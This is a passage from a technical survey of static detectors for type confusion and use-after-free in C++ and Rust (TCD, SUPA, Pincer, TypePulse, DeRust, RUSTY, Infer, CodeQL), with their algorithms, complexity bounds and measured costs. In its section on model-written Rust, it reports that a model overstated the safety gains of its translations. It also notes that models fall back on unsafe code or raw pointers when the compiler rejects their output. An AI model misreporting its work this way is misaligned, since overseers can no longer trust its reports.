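| Only plain `Message` objects | No alarm | Alarm | Stops at the first message |

The last row follows from Pedersen's definition of compatible types, which accepts an object of a parent class where the code expects its child. All five bugs that TCD found in Qt involve such a pair of types, so the rule as merged in 2024 would probably have missed them. To reduce false alarms, the rule also doesn't follow objects through global variables. Nobody appears to have run TCD on the SPEC programs, where the 122 places found by type++ would give a first estimate of TCD's recall.

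### Newer detectors and model-written code

No one appears to have published a newer static detector for C++ that works back from casts as TCD does. CodeQL's rule is the closest, but it has no published measurement of precision or recall. Recent research on static detection has turned to Rust, with *TYPEPULSE* (2025) and *Rusted Types* (Zhuang, Meng and Lyu, 2026). Rust doesn't have the downward casts that cause type confusion in C++.

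Reviewers at LLVM (2026) discussed a proposed local check for casts that reach a derived class through an untyped `void` pointer. One reviewer found that the check missed five ways of writing the same conversion with older C-style casts. A query like TCD's would not depend on how the cast is written, as long as the compiler marked those casts too.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a dedicated C++ type-confusion detector, static or run-time, on code written by language models either. The scan by Shahid and colleagues comes closest, because the CodeQL queries they ran probably included the type-confusion rule. The scan reported no type confusion, but the short stand-alone programs it covered may have contained few class hierarchies.

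## Answering one pointer question at a time: SUPA and use-after-free detectors

To check a cast, TCD only has to find which objects can reach it. A use-after-free also depends on the order of statements, because a program can overwrite a pointer between freeing the memory and reading through that pointer again. In *Demand-Driven Pointer Analysis with Strong Updates via Value-Flow Refinement*, Sui and Xue (2017) presented SUPA, a pointer analysis for C that takes this order into account and answers one question at a time. They tested it on uninitialised pointers, but a detector can use the same kind of answer to find a use-after-free.

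### A cheap first pass over the whole program

SUPA is only partly demand-driven because it runs Andersen's pointer analysis, an exhaustive method from 1994, before answering the first question. *The Fine-Grained and Parallel Complexity of Andersen's Pointer Analysis* (Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis, 2020) calls this method the most commonly used formulation of the problem. Andersen's analysis ignores the order of statements and does not distinguish between a function's callers. It reduces the program to four kinds of statement and has one rule for each.

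| Statement | Rule |
|---|---|
| `a = &b` | `a` may point to `b` |
| `a = b` | `a` may point to anything `b` may point to |
| `a = *b` | If `b` may point to `c`, `a` may point to anything `c` may point to |
| `*a = b` | If `a` may point to `c`, `c` may point to anything `b` may point to |

The analysis applies these rules until they add nothing new. The rules never remove a possibility, so the result is often too broad. For the lines `p = &x; p = &y;`, it reports that `p` may point to `x` or `y`, although only `y` is possible after the second line.

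SUPA uses this result to build a *value-flow graph*, in which each statement is a node and an edge leads from a statement that sets a value to each statement that may read it. For local variables that the program never accesses through a pointer, the edges are exact, because the compiler's intermediate code sets each of these variables in only one place. For memory behind pointers, the edges depend on Andersen's sets. If `*p = x` may write to some object and a later `y = *q` may read from it, the graph connects the two. Edges also run into and out of function calls for any memory that the called function may read or change.

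Running the first pass and building the graph took 532 seconds in total for the text editor vim, the slowest of Sui and Xue's 18 test programs. Both steps have to be redone when the code changes.

### Two questions about the freed buffer

SUPA analyzes C, but the freed buffer in the message program would pose much the same problem for it if the program used `malloc` and `free` instead of `new` and `delete[]`. A detector has to determine which memory `close_packet` releases and which memory `log_packet` prints.

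1. The first search starts at `m->buffer` in `close_packet`. This is a read from memory, so SUPA first has to find which object `m` refers to.
2. `m` is a parameter, and the caller, `read_packet`, passes `text`. That pointer comes from `new TextMessage()`.
3. SUPA now looks for the statement that set the `buffer` field of this message. The value-flow edge leads back to `text->buffer = new char[512]()`, so `close_packet` releases the 512-byte array.
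4. The second search starts at `m->buffer` in `log_packet` and ends at the same array. SUPA stores finished answers and reuses them in later searches.

Both functions use the same array, so the detector only has to check whether the print can run after the release. `read_packet` calls the release function before the print function, so the detector can raise an alarm. Comparing the two calls, rather than the `delete[]` and the read inside them, avoids the restriction that probably makes CodeQL's rule discard this pair. The same comparison finds a double free if the second function releases the array instead of printing it.

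A detector can start at each release, follow the released address forward through the graph, and run precise pointer queries only for the uses it reaches, rather than for every pointer in the program.

### Writes that replace the old value

Suppose the programmer repairs the flaw by giving the message an empty text when it closes:

```cpp
static char empty[1];

void close_packet(Message* m) {
    delete[] m->buffer;
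    m->buffer = empty;
}
```

`log_packet` now prints an empty line. A backward search from its read reaches the new write in `close_packet` and finds `empty`. If the analysis can prove that this write replaced the old address, the search stops there. Sui and Xue call such a write a *strong update*. Otherwise, the analysis has to treat the write as a *weak update*, which adds a possible value and keeps the old ones. The search then continues to the 512-byte array, and the detector raises a false alarm.

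A strong update requires that the pointer refer to exactly one object in the analysis, and that this object represent exactly one object in the running program. The second condition often fails for heap memory, because an analysis usually treats everything created by a given `new` expression as one object, although the program may run that expression many times. When SUPA considers only the order of statements, it therefore treats every write to a heap object as weak. When it also distinguishes between callers, it allows a strong update to a heap object if the chain of calls that created the object has no loop or recursion. That rule should cover the repaired `close_packet`. But if `read_packet` created its messages in a loop, the write would be weak and the false alarm would remain.

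Sui and Xue found a similar case in milc, a physics program. Three callers each pass the function `qcdhdr_get_str` a pointer to one of their own variables, and the function writes to that variable. An analysis that merges the callers finds three possible targets for the write, so it can't treat any of the variables as initialised. SUPA reported three possibly uninitialised objects in milc without context sensitivity and none with it. The average time per question rose from 0.02 to 14.5 milliseconds.

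### When the budget runs out

SUPA's budget is the number of value-flow edges it may follow to answer one question. It can use up to three levels of precision. It first accounts for both the order of statements and the differences between callers. If that search exceeds its budget, SUPA starts again with a second budget and accounts only for the order of statements. If that budget also runs out, SUPA returns the points-to set that Andersen's analysis already computed.

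If the first pass was sound, the coarser answers include every object the pointer can refer to, but they may also include objects it never refers to. In the repaired message program, a search that ran out of budget would return both `empty` and the 512-byte array, which would cause a false alarm rather than a missed flaw.

Sui and Xue tested SUPA on 18 C programs totaling 2.26 million lines. They added an imaginary write after each stack or heap allocation that the program leaves unset. This write fills the new memory with a marker, and SUPA then checked whether a pointer could still hold the marker when the program read that pointer. They asked only about pointers that Andersen's analysis had not already cleared, which left 38,792 questions.

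Sui and Xue compared SUPA with an exhaustive analysis that also respects the order of statements but doesn't distinguish between callers. With a budget of 10,000 edges and the same kind of precision, SUPA proved 97.4% as many pointers initialised as the exhaustive analysis did. It took an average of 0.18 seconds and 65 KB of memory per question. With 200,000 edges, the averages rose to 2.76 seconds and 436 KB, and no question used more than 3 MB. These memory figures exclude the value-flow graph, because they started measuring after SUPA had built it.

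With a budget of 200,000 edges, SUPA gave the same answers as the exhaustive analysis on 16 of the 18 programs. On the other two, vim and the parser generator bison, it reported 35 and 16 more possibly uninitialised objects. The budget matters most for programs such as bison, where more than half of the value-flow edges lie on cycles, because SUPA goes around a cycle again whenever it finds a new possible object. Calls through function pointers also use up the budget, since SUPA must determine which functions each call may reach before it can continue. The game program gnugo has 23,150 edges for such calls.

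Distinguishing between callers helped less than tracking the order of statements. With an extra 10,000 edges allowed for it, the number of possibly uninitialised objects across the 18 programs fell from 976 to 936, and it didn't change in 11 of them. One of those 11 was the text tool sed, where the average time per question rose from 0.36 to 4.7 seconds.

Sui and Xue measured precision by agreement with the exhaustive analysis, not by checking which warnings were real bugs. Both analyses ignore the conditions on a path, so both would raise a false alarm about a program that calls `close_packet` only if `done` is true and `log_packet` only if it is false. Sui and Xue suggest adding path conditions as a further level. CRED and Pinpoint, two research detectors from 2018, look up pointer facts on demand and also test whether the conditions between a release and a use can all be true at once.

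### When asking one question at a time costs more

The total time depends on how many pointer questions a detector needs answered. The totals below are SUPA's average time per question multiplied by the number of questions, with a budget of 10,000 edges. Neither column includes the time for the first pass, which both analyses need.

| Program | Lines | Questions | SUPA, all questions (seconds) | Exhaustive analysis (seconds) |
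|---|---|---|---|---|
| sed | 38,600 | 1,191 | 424 | 5 |
| bison | 113,300 | 4,408 | 2,052 | 44 |
| sendmail | 259,900 | 2,715 | 544 | 349 |
| bash | 155,900 | 5,103 | 963 | 2,591 |
| vim | 413,100 | 6,753 | 1,139 | 13,823 |
| emacs | 431,900 | 4,438 | 707 | 8,048 |
| All 18 programs | 2,263,000 | 38,792 | 6,910 | 24,966 |

SUPA was faster overall only because of three programs, bash, vim and emacs. The exhaustive analysis was faster on 12 of the 18 programs. On sed, it took about as long as SUPA takes to answer 15 average questions, so the exhaustive analysis would be faster for a detector with more questions than that. On emacs, the break-even point is about 50,000 questions.

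SUPA can also answer several questions in parallel. With eight threads, it was 3.05 times faster on average and up to 6.9 times faster.

Sui and Xue prove that SUPA is at best as precise as the exhaustive analysis it imitates, but other demand-driven analyses can be more precise than exhaustive ones. In *Demand-driven Alias Analysis*, Jaiswal, Khedker and Chakraborty (2018) point out that some imprecision comes from treating several objects as one. If an analysis treats all text messages as one object, it will report that each message may hold any other message's buffer. A demand-driven search about one message avoids this mistake if it never has to look at the others.

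In C and C++, earlier demand-driven methods lost that advantage. When a search reaches a write through a pointer, it must also work out what that pointer can point to, because the write might affect the object being followed. This extra query can bring the irrelevant objects back in. Jaiswal and colleagues changed which extra queries the search makes at such writes and tested the method on C++ virtual calls, where the object's type decides which function runs. In most cases their method was more than twice as fast as the exhaustive analysis. It also reduced the number of possible types to consider, by 60% for the program dealII.

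### Why the analysis can't be exact

An exact analysis would have to match every return with the right call and every field read with the right write. Thomas Reps proved in 2000 that doing both is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every program in finite time.

Each half is manageable on its own. To match calls with returns, an analyzer can keep a stack of open calls, adding one when it enters a function and removing it when it leaves. To match field writes with reads, it needs a second stack, for values the program has stored in objects and not yet read out. The two stacks grow and shrink independently, and a machine with two independent stacks can carry out any computation, so an exact answer would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

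Practical analyses sacrifice some exactness. SUPA tracks at most three call sites in its experiments and merges callers within groups of functions that call each other recursively. Andersen's analysis ignores callers and statement order, which makes it less exact but guarantees that it finishes.

### How hard a single question can be

Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis proved that Andersen's analysis takes at most on the order of n³ steps for a program with n pointers, regardless of how many statements it has. Ten times as many pointers can therefore require a thousand times as many steps.

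A single question, such as whether `a` may point to `b`, has only a yes or no for an answer, so it might seem much cheaper. Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis showed that it isn't in the worst case, by turning a different problem into a pointer question. The problem is to decide whether a network contains a triangle, which is three points that are all connected to each other. For a network with points 1, 2 and 3, the essential lines are:

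```c
b2 = &c1;   // 2 and 1 are connected
a3 = b2;    // 3 and 2 are connected
*a3 = d1;   // 3 and 1 are connected
d1 = &s;    // always present
```

The question is whether `c1` may point to `s`. The first two lines make `a3` point to `c1`, so the third copies `d1` into `c1`. The fourth line puts the address of `s` in `d1`, and Andersen's analysis counts it even though it comes last, so the answer is yes. If any of the three connections were missing, so would its line, and the answer would be no.

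For a larger network, the construction adds chains of pointers that connect every possible triangle to the same question about `c1`, so a fast way to answer one pointer question would also be a fast way to find triangles. Researchers believe that no *combinatorial* algorithm can find triangles in substantially fewer than n³ steps. This belief follows from the combinatorial Boolean matrix multiplication hypothesis, which is about multiplying matrices of zeros and ones. "Combinatorial" has no agreed formal definition, but it roughly means that an algorithm avoids the algebraic cancellations behind fast matrix multiplication.

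### What still stands after the refutations of 2026

Lower bounds of this kind depend on unproved hypotheses, and several well-known hypotheses were refuted in the autumn of 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about logical formulas, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it, which also refuted its strong form. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) lists two more refuted hypotheses and refutes another, about finding groups of connected points in a generalised network. All of these refutations use algebraic algorithms.

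The cubic lower bound on answering a single Andersen question still holds, because it rests on a hypothesis about combinatorial algorithms, which an algebraic algorithm can't refute. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of CFL Reachability* (2023) extends the bound to programs with few statements per pointer. That result also holds, because it rests on a hypothesis about combinatorial algorithms for finding groups of k mutually connected points.

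Neither result rules out a faster algebraic algorithm for Andersen's analysis. Fast matrix multiplication can find triangles in about n^2.25 steps, by the latest exponent Fischer cites, so the triangle construction can't show that a pointer question needs more than that. It is unknown whether an algebraic method could answer every question in fewer than n³ steps, but recent surprising algebraic results make it easier to imagine.

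Another of Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis's bounds has weaker support. It covers questions where a short sequence of statements is enough to show that one pointer may refer to an object, and it puts the worst case for one such question at about n². The bound relies on the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis. Given n lists of zeros and ones, the task is to find two that never have a one in the same position, and the hypothesis holds that no method does this in substantially fewer than n² steps. A main reason to believe this was that the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied it. The hypothesis that Fischer refuted had also supported a version of it.

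The Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis could still be true even though it has lost its support. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow makes this point about all the results derived from the two exponential-time hypotheses. *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (November 2026) still treats the hypothesis as open and derives new lower bounds from it.

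| Result | What it assumes | After the refutations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of calls and fields is undecidable | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| One Andersen question takes about n³ steps in the worst case | Combinatorial Boolean matrix multiplication | Stands for combinatorial algorithms |
| The same, with few statements per pointer | Combinatorial k-clique | Stands for combinatorial algorithms |
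| One question with a short explanation takes about n² steps in the worst case | Orthogonal Vectors | Open, with less reason to believe it |

Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis also proved that a single Andersen question is P-complete, so using many processors is unlikely to speed it up dramatically in the worst case. This result doesn't depend on any of the refuted hypotheses. SUPA can still gain from eight threads because it spreads different questions over them rather than splitting up a single question.

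### Why ordinary programs cost less

Sui and Xue count about 755,000 pointers in Emacs. If Andersen's analysis took n³ steps for n pointers, it would need almost 14 years at a billion steps per second. The actual first pass, including building the value-flow graph, took 283 seconds.

The worst-case program in the triangle proof is unlike anything a programmer would write. Its chains of pointers to pointers have as many levels as the network has points. C programmers rarely use more than two or three levels, although linked data structures can create longer chains in memory.

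Mathiasen and Pavlogiannis also note that the analysis takes about n² steps under certain sparsity conditions, which many programs meet naturally. If the bound from *The Fine-Grained Complexity of CFL Reachability* holds, those conditions must include more than having few statements per pointer.

They also found that the analysis takes less computation if an explanation may use only a limited number of writes through pointers (statements like `*a = b`). With a small limit, the exhaustive analysis reduces to a modest number of matrix multiplications. They used an exponent of 2.373 for those, so the newer one improves this bound too. Each round of the method allows one more such write, and an analyzer can stop after any round with a guarantee about what it has covered. Unlike SUPA's budget, whose coarser answers cause false alarms, this limit may leave out facts that need more writes, so a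 detector that relied on them could miss a flaw.

The time per question also varied widely in SUPA's tests. About 80% of the questions took much less than the average time, and the slowest took around ten times the average. In hmmer, a program for comparing biological sequences, only three questions used up a budget of 10,000 edges. Most searches are short because they soon reach an allocation or a strong update, so a detector's budget mainly affects the few that don't.

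## Tracing raw pointers in unsafe Rust: Pincer

A detector for C has to suspect almost every pointer, and the number of questions decided whether SUPA beat an exhaustive analysis. Rust offers far fewer suspects. Its compiler rejects most memory errors, and those that remain involve code that programmers have put under the keyword `unsafe`. Pincer, a tool that Wei Li, Wenyao Chen and Jingling Xue published in 2026, takes advantage of this by asking questions only about pointers that the compiler doesn't check. (Xue is also one of SUPA's two authors.)

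### Where the compiler stops checking

Rust's compiler checks one function at a time and learns about the others only from their signatures, which declare what a function takes and returns. In ordinary Rust, that is enough to stop code from using a value after it has been freed. Every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a *reference*, whose type includes a *lifetime*, the part of the program in which the reference is valid. The compiler rejects any reference that could outlive the owner.

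A *raw pointer* is an address without a lifetime, as in C. This program compiles:

```rust
fn start_of_copy(text: &str) -> *const u8 {
    let copy = text.to_owned();
    copy.as_ptr()
}                               // Rust frees copy here

fn log_packet(text: &str) {
    let p = start_of_copy(text);
    let first = unsafe { *p };  // reads the freed memory
    println!("{first}");
}
```

If `start_of_copy` returned a reference to `copy`, the compiler would reject the function without looking at `log_packet`. A raw pointer has no lifetime for the compiler to check. Safe code can create, copy and convert raw pointers. Rust requires `unsafe` only for reading or writing through them and for a few other actions, such as calling a C function. Inside an `unsafe` block, the programmer has to make sure the pointer is valid.

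The result is a cross-function flaw, since only the code of `start_of_copy` shows that the address is no longer valid.

The compiler misses type confusion in the same way. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, ordinary code turns a pointer to one byte into a pointer to a four-byte number. An `unsafe` read through the new pointer then includes three unrelated neighbouring bytes.

### Two searches from one pointer

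Pincer runs inside the Rust compiler. According to the README in rustanlys' *Pincer* GitHub repository, the tool builds a call graph, then starts a query at each call that produces a raw pointer. The default list includes `as_ptr`, `as_mut_ptr` and C functions that return pointers. In the example, the query starts at `copy.as_ptr()`.

1. A backward search looks for the pointer's origin. It goes from `as_ptr` to `copy` and then to `text.to_owned()`, which allocates the memory.
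2. A forward search starts at that allocation and collects its aliases, which are `copy`, the value that `start_of_copy` returns, and `p` in `log_packet`.
3. A *typestate analysis* follows the aliases along every path. In this kind of analysis, each object has a state that determines which operations are legal. `copy` goes out of scope at the end of `start_of_copy`, so the later read through `p` is a use-after-free.

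Pincer also tracks whether each pointer may be null and covers the paths a program takes when it panics, which is Rust's response to an unrecoverable error. Rust frees local variables during a panic, so careless unsafe code can cause a double free that never happens in a normal run.

Pincer doesn't trace a raw pointer if the call that produced it isn't on its list of starting points. Developers can add patterns to the list, but they then have to rebuild the tool. Pincer also depends on a preview version of the compiler from October 2024, so it can't scan a project that needs newer language features.

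### The IFDS framework

Both searches use *IFDS* (interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset), a framework that Thomas Reps, Susan Horwitz and Mooly Sagiv introduced in 1995. An IFDS analysis follows values across function calls and computes a subset of a finite set of facts for each point in the program. One such fact is "`p` may refer to the memory of `copy`". "Distributive" means that a statement acts on each fact separately, so the analysis never needs to consider two facts together to determine the effect on either one.

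These conditions turn the analysis into a search for paths in a graph. Each node pairs a program point with a fact, and an edge joins two nodes wherever a statement carries one fact over into another. A fact may hold at a point if a path leads to that node from the start of the search and every return on the path matches its call. The analysis also records which facts at each function's entry lead to which facts at its exit, and reuses this summary at every call to the function.

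In the worst case, the work IFDS does grows with E × D³, where E is the number of edges in the program's control flow and D is the number of possible facts. Tracking only one pointer's aliases keeps D small, which is the main reason to combine IFDS with demand-driven analysis.

IFDS matches calls with returns exactly, even in recursive programs. It avoids Reps's undecidability result because its set of facts is finite, so the analysis has to cut off unlimited chains of nested fields at some point.

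Writes through pointers don't fit the framework neatly because they make two facts interact. The effect of `*a = p` depends on what else refers to the same object as `a`. Analyses of this kind usually start another backward search for that object's other names, which is probably why Li, Chen and Xue call Pincer's searches "mutually bidirectional".

Pincer also uses Rust's rules to skip code. While a mutable reference to some memory is in use, Rust allows no other reference to that memory, so in safe regions Pincer can often rule out interference without a search. It can also run under a budget, and it ignores some cases by design to save time, which can make it miss real bugs.

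Li, Chen and Xue built Pincer because they consider existing whole-program analyses for Rust prone to misses and false alarms. They report that Pincer is more accurate than those analyses on vulnerable programs and large Rust projects, with practical overhead. Neither the abstract nor the README gives figures for recall, false alarms, time or memory, so they don't show how large the advantage is.

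### Type confusion: TypePulse and DeRust

Pincer looks for use-after-free and double free. Two other tools, TypePulse and DeRust, look for type confusion in Rust, and each team describes its tool as the first to do so.

*TYPEPULSE* starts with 32 reports from 2019 to 2024 in RustSec, a public database of flaws in Rust packages. Of these, 26 were real type confusions of three kinds.

- *Misalignment* (7 bugs). Rust requires a four-byte number to have an address divisible by four, but a single byte can be anywhere. In `rand_core`, a package for random numbers, `fill_bytes` treated its caller's bytes as larger numbers. The developers had restricted this code to x86 processors, which tolerate misaligned addresses, but the compiler optimises on the assumption that addresses are aligned.
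- *Inconsistent layout* (10 bugs). The compiler may order the fields of two similar types differently. In `prettytable-rs`, which prints tables, a conversion between two such types made a table with one row appear to have 93,825,009,397,280 rows.
- *Mismatched scope* (9 bugs). The new type lets code create invalid values or change data that should be read-only.

The second example is visible at the cast, where both types appear, but the first depends on the caller, because only the caller determines where the bytes are.

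TypePulse collects the source and destination types of each conversion. If a function is generic (works on many types), TypePulse works out which types its declaration allows. It then checks whether the program can use the invalid pointer, and raises no alarm if the developer has written a check that prevents the bug. It also needs its own kind of call graph, because one function may create an object that another converts, even though neither calls the other.

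DeRust traces data forward from the conversion to a dangerous use, whereas TCD traces backward from a C++ cast to the object's allocation. Zhuang and colleagues count a conversion as a bug only if the converted value reaches an operation such as an out-of-bounds read or an access to freed memory.

| | TypePulse | DeRust |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 26 of 26 from RustSec | 29 of 29 from RustSec, 60 of 60 synthetic |
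| Popular packages scanned | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| New bugs | 71 | 54 |
| New bugs that developers had confirmed | 32 | 42 |

The perfect scores on known bugs are weak evidence of recall. TypePulse's three kinds of bug came from the same 26 bugs that the team then used as a test, and Zhuang and colleagues wrote DeRust's 60 synthetic bugs themselves. The new bugs the tools found are better evidence that they work on unfamiliar code. Both teams checked these bugs by hand, but the totals leave out false alarms, so they don't show the tools' precision.

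The two tools also define type confusion differently. Of DeRust's 54 new bugs, 27 are out-of-bounds accesses, 22 corrupt data and five leave a dangling pointer, a pointer to memory the program has already freed. Zhuang and colleagues compared DeRust with the general Rust checker Clippy and three research tools, which found few of the bugs. They did not compare it with TypePulse. Running both on the same packages would show how much their findings overlap.

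In *CULPA* (2026), a later project from the TypePulse group, Chen, Lu and colleagues criticise detectors that each cover one class of bug. Their tool is meant to cover memory-safety bugs in unsafe Rust generally, by checking the safety requirements of unsafe operations.

### From Rust into C: RUSTY

Many Rust programs call C libraries, and Rust's compiler can't check what the C code does with a pointer. In *RUSTY*, Liu and Hua describe a critical flaw from 2018 in the Rust package for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A Rust function created an object and took a raw pointer to it with `as_ptr`. The object's scope ended just before the function passed the pointer to the C function `CMS_sign`, so Rust had already freed the object and `CMS_sign` read freed memory. The C function would have worked correctly with a valid pointer.

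RUSTY translates the Rust and C code into LLVM's intermediate representation and links them into one program. It traces every pointer that crosses between the languages backward to its allocation and then forward to its uses, marking the functions it passes through. A more compute-intensive analysis then simulates only the marked functions and tracks which memory the program has allocated or freed.

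Liu and Hua report a true positive rate of 76% on real-world flaws. The term normally means recall, but static analysis papers sometimes use it for precision. RUSTY treats all Rust code as safe except calls to other languages, so it would miss the flaw in `log_packet`. If `log_packet` passed `p` to a C function instead of reading it, the flaw would be within RUSTY's scope.

### Unsafe code in a model's Rust

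The largest published measurement of unsafe code in model-written Rust comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 4% of the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were inside an `unsafe` block. The code had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, and 78% of the blocks were a single line, usually a pointer from C++ or a call into a C library.

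An AI-generated audit by Bun (2026) of the 13,365 unsafe blocks that existed in late May estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code and would have to keep about 4,000. It also found functions that looked safe from outside but let their callers cause memory errors.

One flaw from the port resembles the OpenSSL case. The model wrote code that passed a pipe object to libuv, a C library for input and output, to be closed. libuv closes the pipe later, but Rust freed the object as soon as the surrounding block ended. libuv would have used the freed memory, and its final callback would have freed it again. The code compiled, and the faulty lines, at least in Sumner's condensed version, contain no `unsafe`. A second instance of Claude, instructed to look for bugs, caught the flaw before the merge. To find it, an analyzer would have had to follow the pointer into libuv and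 back out through the callback.

Rust's bounds checks also limited some of the damage. The translation carried over a Zig mistake that could write one entry past the end of a list, but the check stopped the program before the write.

Bun is unusual because it depends heavily on C and C++ and because Sumner wanted a close copy of the Zig code rather than natural Rust. But *AdaTrans* (2026), a paper on translating C into Rust, also reports that models often use `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers when the compiler rejects their code. A model that first wrote `start_of_copy` with a reference could get it to compile by returning a raw pointer, which would produce the flawed program above.

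A model's own account of its unsafe code is unreliable. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) used a script to count unsafe blocks and lines in translated programs, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini often overstated its safety improvements. The model also tended to add a setting that forbids unsafe code, which doesn't by itself make a translation safe.

These counts measure unsafe code, not bugs. Researchers have tested whether known flaws in C programs survive when a model translates the programs into Rust, and Rust's built-in checks caught only some of the flaws. No published study seems to have run Pincer, TypePulse, DeRust or RUSTY on model-written Rust.

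### Small unsafe regions, long searches

Li, Chen and Xue argue that demand-driven analysis suits Rust because unsafe code is typically small and isolated. In a 2020 study that partly supports this, Astrauskas, Matheja and Poli found that most unsafe code is simple and well encapsulated, but that programmers use it extensively, especially to call code written in other languages.

Small unsafe regions keep the number of pointer queries down. If each of Bun's 13,000 unsafe keywords led to one query, and each query took as long as SUPA's did on C programs, the total would be about 39 minutes with the smaller budget and 10 hours with the larger one. These totals are rough because Pincer is a different tool and many unsafe lines need no pointer query.

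The searches can still be long because they don't stay inside the unsafe code. *Rethinking Toolchain Design for Rust* sorts 70 memory bugs by where the mistake was and where it did harm. In 31 of them, a mistake in safe code did harm in unsafe code, and 28 of those were buffer overflows or use-after-frees. In another 15, a mistake in unsafe code did harm in safe code. So 46 of the 70 bugs (66%) crossed between safe and unsafe code. Some may have done so within one function, but a tool that analyzed only the unsafe blocks would miss part of each of these bugs.

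Containers lengthen the search for a raw pointer's allocation. A Rust `String` wraps a list, which wraps further types around the raw pointer, so the search may pass through several library functions. That chain can be longer than the three call sites that TCD and SUPA track.

Some of a library's callers may not have been written yet. In the TypePulse study, the function `as_bytes_mut` let callers modify a value as raw bytes and accepted any type that met a few general conditions. A caller could pass it a reference to read-only text and then change the text. A backward search from the unsafe conversion reaches the function's parameter and finds no caller in the package. To report the bug, a tool has to consider every type the declaration allows, as TypePulse does, instead of looking for where an actual value came from.

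Searches can also reach code that isn't Rust. According to Bun's audit, most of its unsafe calls into C and C++ will probably stay, behind safe wrappers. Pincer analyzes a Rust-only representation of the program, so it can't follow a pointer into the C code behind those calls. RUSTY can, but it has to analyze the C source too. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used language-model agents to audit such wrappers instead. Repeated audits of the same code gave partly different results, so several together found more bugs than any one alone.

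## The bill for scanning every change: Infer and CodeQL

The research detectors described so far each analyzed a fixed version of a program. Agents change code many times a day, and any change can complete a flaw whose other parts are already in the repository. A team that wants to catch such flaws has to run, and pay for, a new scan after every change.

Infer and CodeQL, two widely used analyzers, reuse work in different ways. Infer, an open-source tool from Meta, summarises each function once and reuses the summary wherever the program calls that function. CodeQL can reuse a stored database of the program and add only the changed files to it.

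### One moved line

Suppose that `read_packet` in the message program used to log each packet before closing it, which is correct. An agent then moves one line:

```diff
     route(text);
-    log_packet(text);
     close_packet(text);
+    log_packet(text);
     delete text;
```

The move creates the use-after-free, although the agent edited neither `close_packet` nor `log_packet`.

### Infer: a summary for each function

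An Infer summary consists of pairs of conditions that Infer works out from the code. The first condition in each pair describes the memory the function needs when it starts, and the second describes the memory it leaves behind. `close_packet` needs `m->buffer` to point to allocated memory, which it frees. `log_packet` also needs allocated memory but leaves it unchanged.

After the agent's edit, Infer has to analyze `read_packet` again. It applies the two stored summaries in the new order and finds that `log_packet` uses memory that `close_packet` has just released. It can report the use-after-free without reanalyzing `log_packet` or `close_packet`.

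*Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Infer schedules this work. When Infer reaches a call, it does one of four things.

1. If the database already has a summary of the called function, Infer uses it.
2. If Infer has no source code for the function, it falls back on rules of thumb for unknown functions.
3. If it is already in the middle of analyzing the function, the program is recursive, and Infer applies a separate rule for that.
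4. Otherwise, it pauses, analyzes the called function, stores the summary and continues.

This order runs from a function to the functions it calls. Suppose the agent had instead added the `delete[]` to `close_packet` and had not changed the file containing `read_packet`. An analysis that started only from the changed functions would give `close_packet` a new summary but would not apply it in `read_packet`, so the flaw would go undetected until something triggered an analysis of `read_packet`.

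Facebook's use of Infer is the best-documented deployment, though most of the figures are old. By 2019, Facebook ran Infer on every proposed change to its mobile apps and C++ services, which had tens of millions of lines of code. The check took 15 minutes on average, while scanning a whole app could take more than an hour. Infer analyzed the code before and after each change and reported only the new alarms. That comparison would catch the moved line, because the alarm is new even though the release and the read already existed.

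The timing of Infer's reports mattered as much as their accuracy. Facebook first ran Infer overnight and assigned the results to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When Facebook ran the same analysis during code review and posted the results as comments on the change, developers fixed more than 70%. Facebook (2017) also reported that, for several bug types, most of the bugs Infer had found were interprocedural.

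Vanegue and colleagues report a more recent deployment, in which Meta ran a new Infer check for endless recursion on changes to its code in Hack, its variant of PHP. Within a few weeks, the check stopped tens of faulty functions from entering a code base of hundreds of millions of lines. In most cases, two or three functions called each other in a circle, which a check of one function alone could not detect.

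### How long Infer takes

Vanegue and colleagues also published run times for 23 open-source projects totaling 50.1 million lines. Their tool, Pulse∞, looks for code that never finishes, such as an infinite loop, rather than memory-safety bugs, but it is built on Pulse, Infer's memory checker, and uses the same summaries. All the runs used one 32-core server.

| Project | Lines | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|
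| CryptoPP (encryption, C++) | 51,000 | 2 min 25 s |
| mbedTLS (encryption, C) | 554,000 | 25 s |
| OpenSSL (encryption, C) | 804,000 | 1 min 26 s |
| gpac (multimedia, C) | 911,000 | 45 min |
| BDE (Bloomberg's C++ libraries) | 4,030,000 | 1 min 44 s |
| Wireshark (network analysis, C) | 5,600,000 | 6 min 25 s |
| Linux kernel 5.19.1 (C) | 26,000,000 | 10 min 35 s |

Program size predicts these times poorly. The 23 projects took 91 minutes in total, and gpac took almost half of that. Infer analyzed the Linux kernel at about 41,000 lines a second and gpac at about 340. Vanegue and colleagues don't explain the difference, report memory use or say whether the times include compilation.

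They reviewed all 287 alerts by hand. Of these, 39 were bugs and 36 were loops the programmers had meant to run forever.

### CodeQL: a database, then queries

A full CodeQL scan builds a database and then runs every query in the chosen suite. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) timed both steps on Go projects and reports a median of 144 seconds to build the database, 70 seconds to analyze it and 219 seconds in total. Snyk Code took a median of 16 seconds on the same projects.

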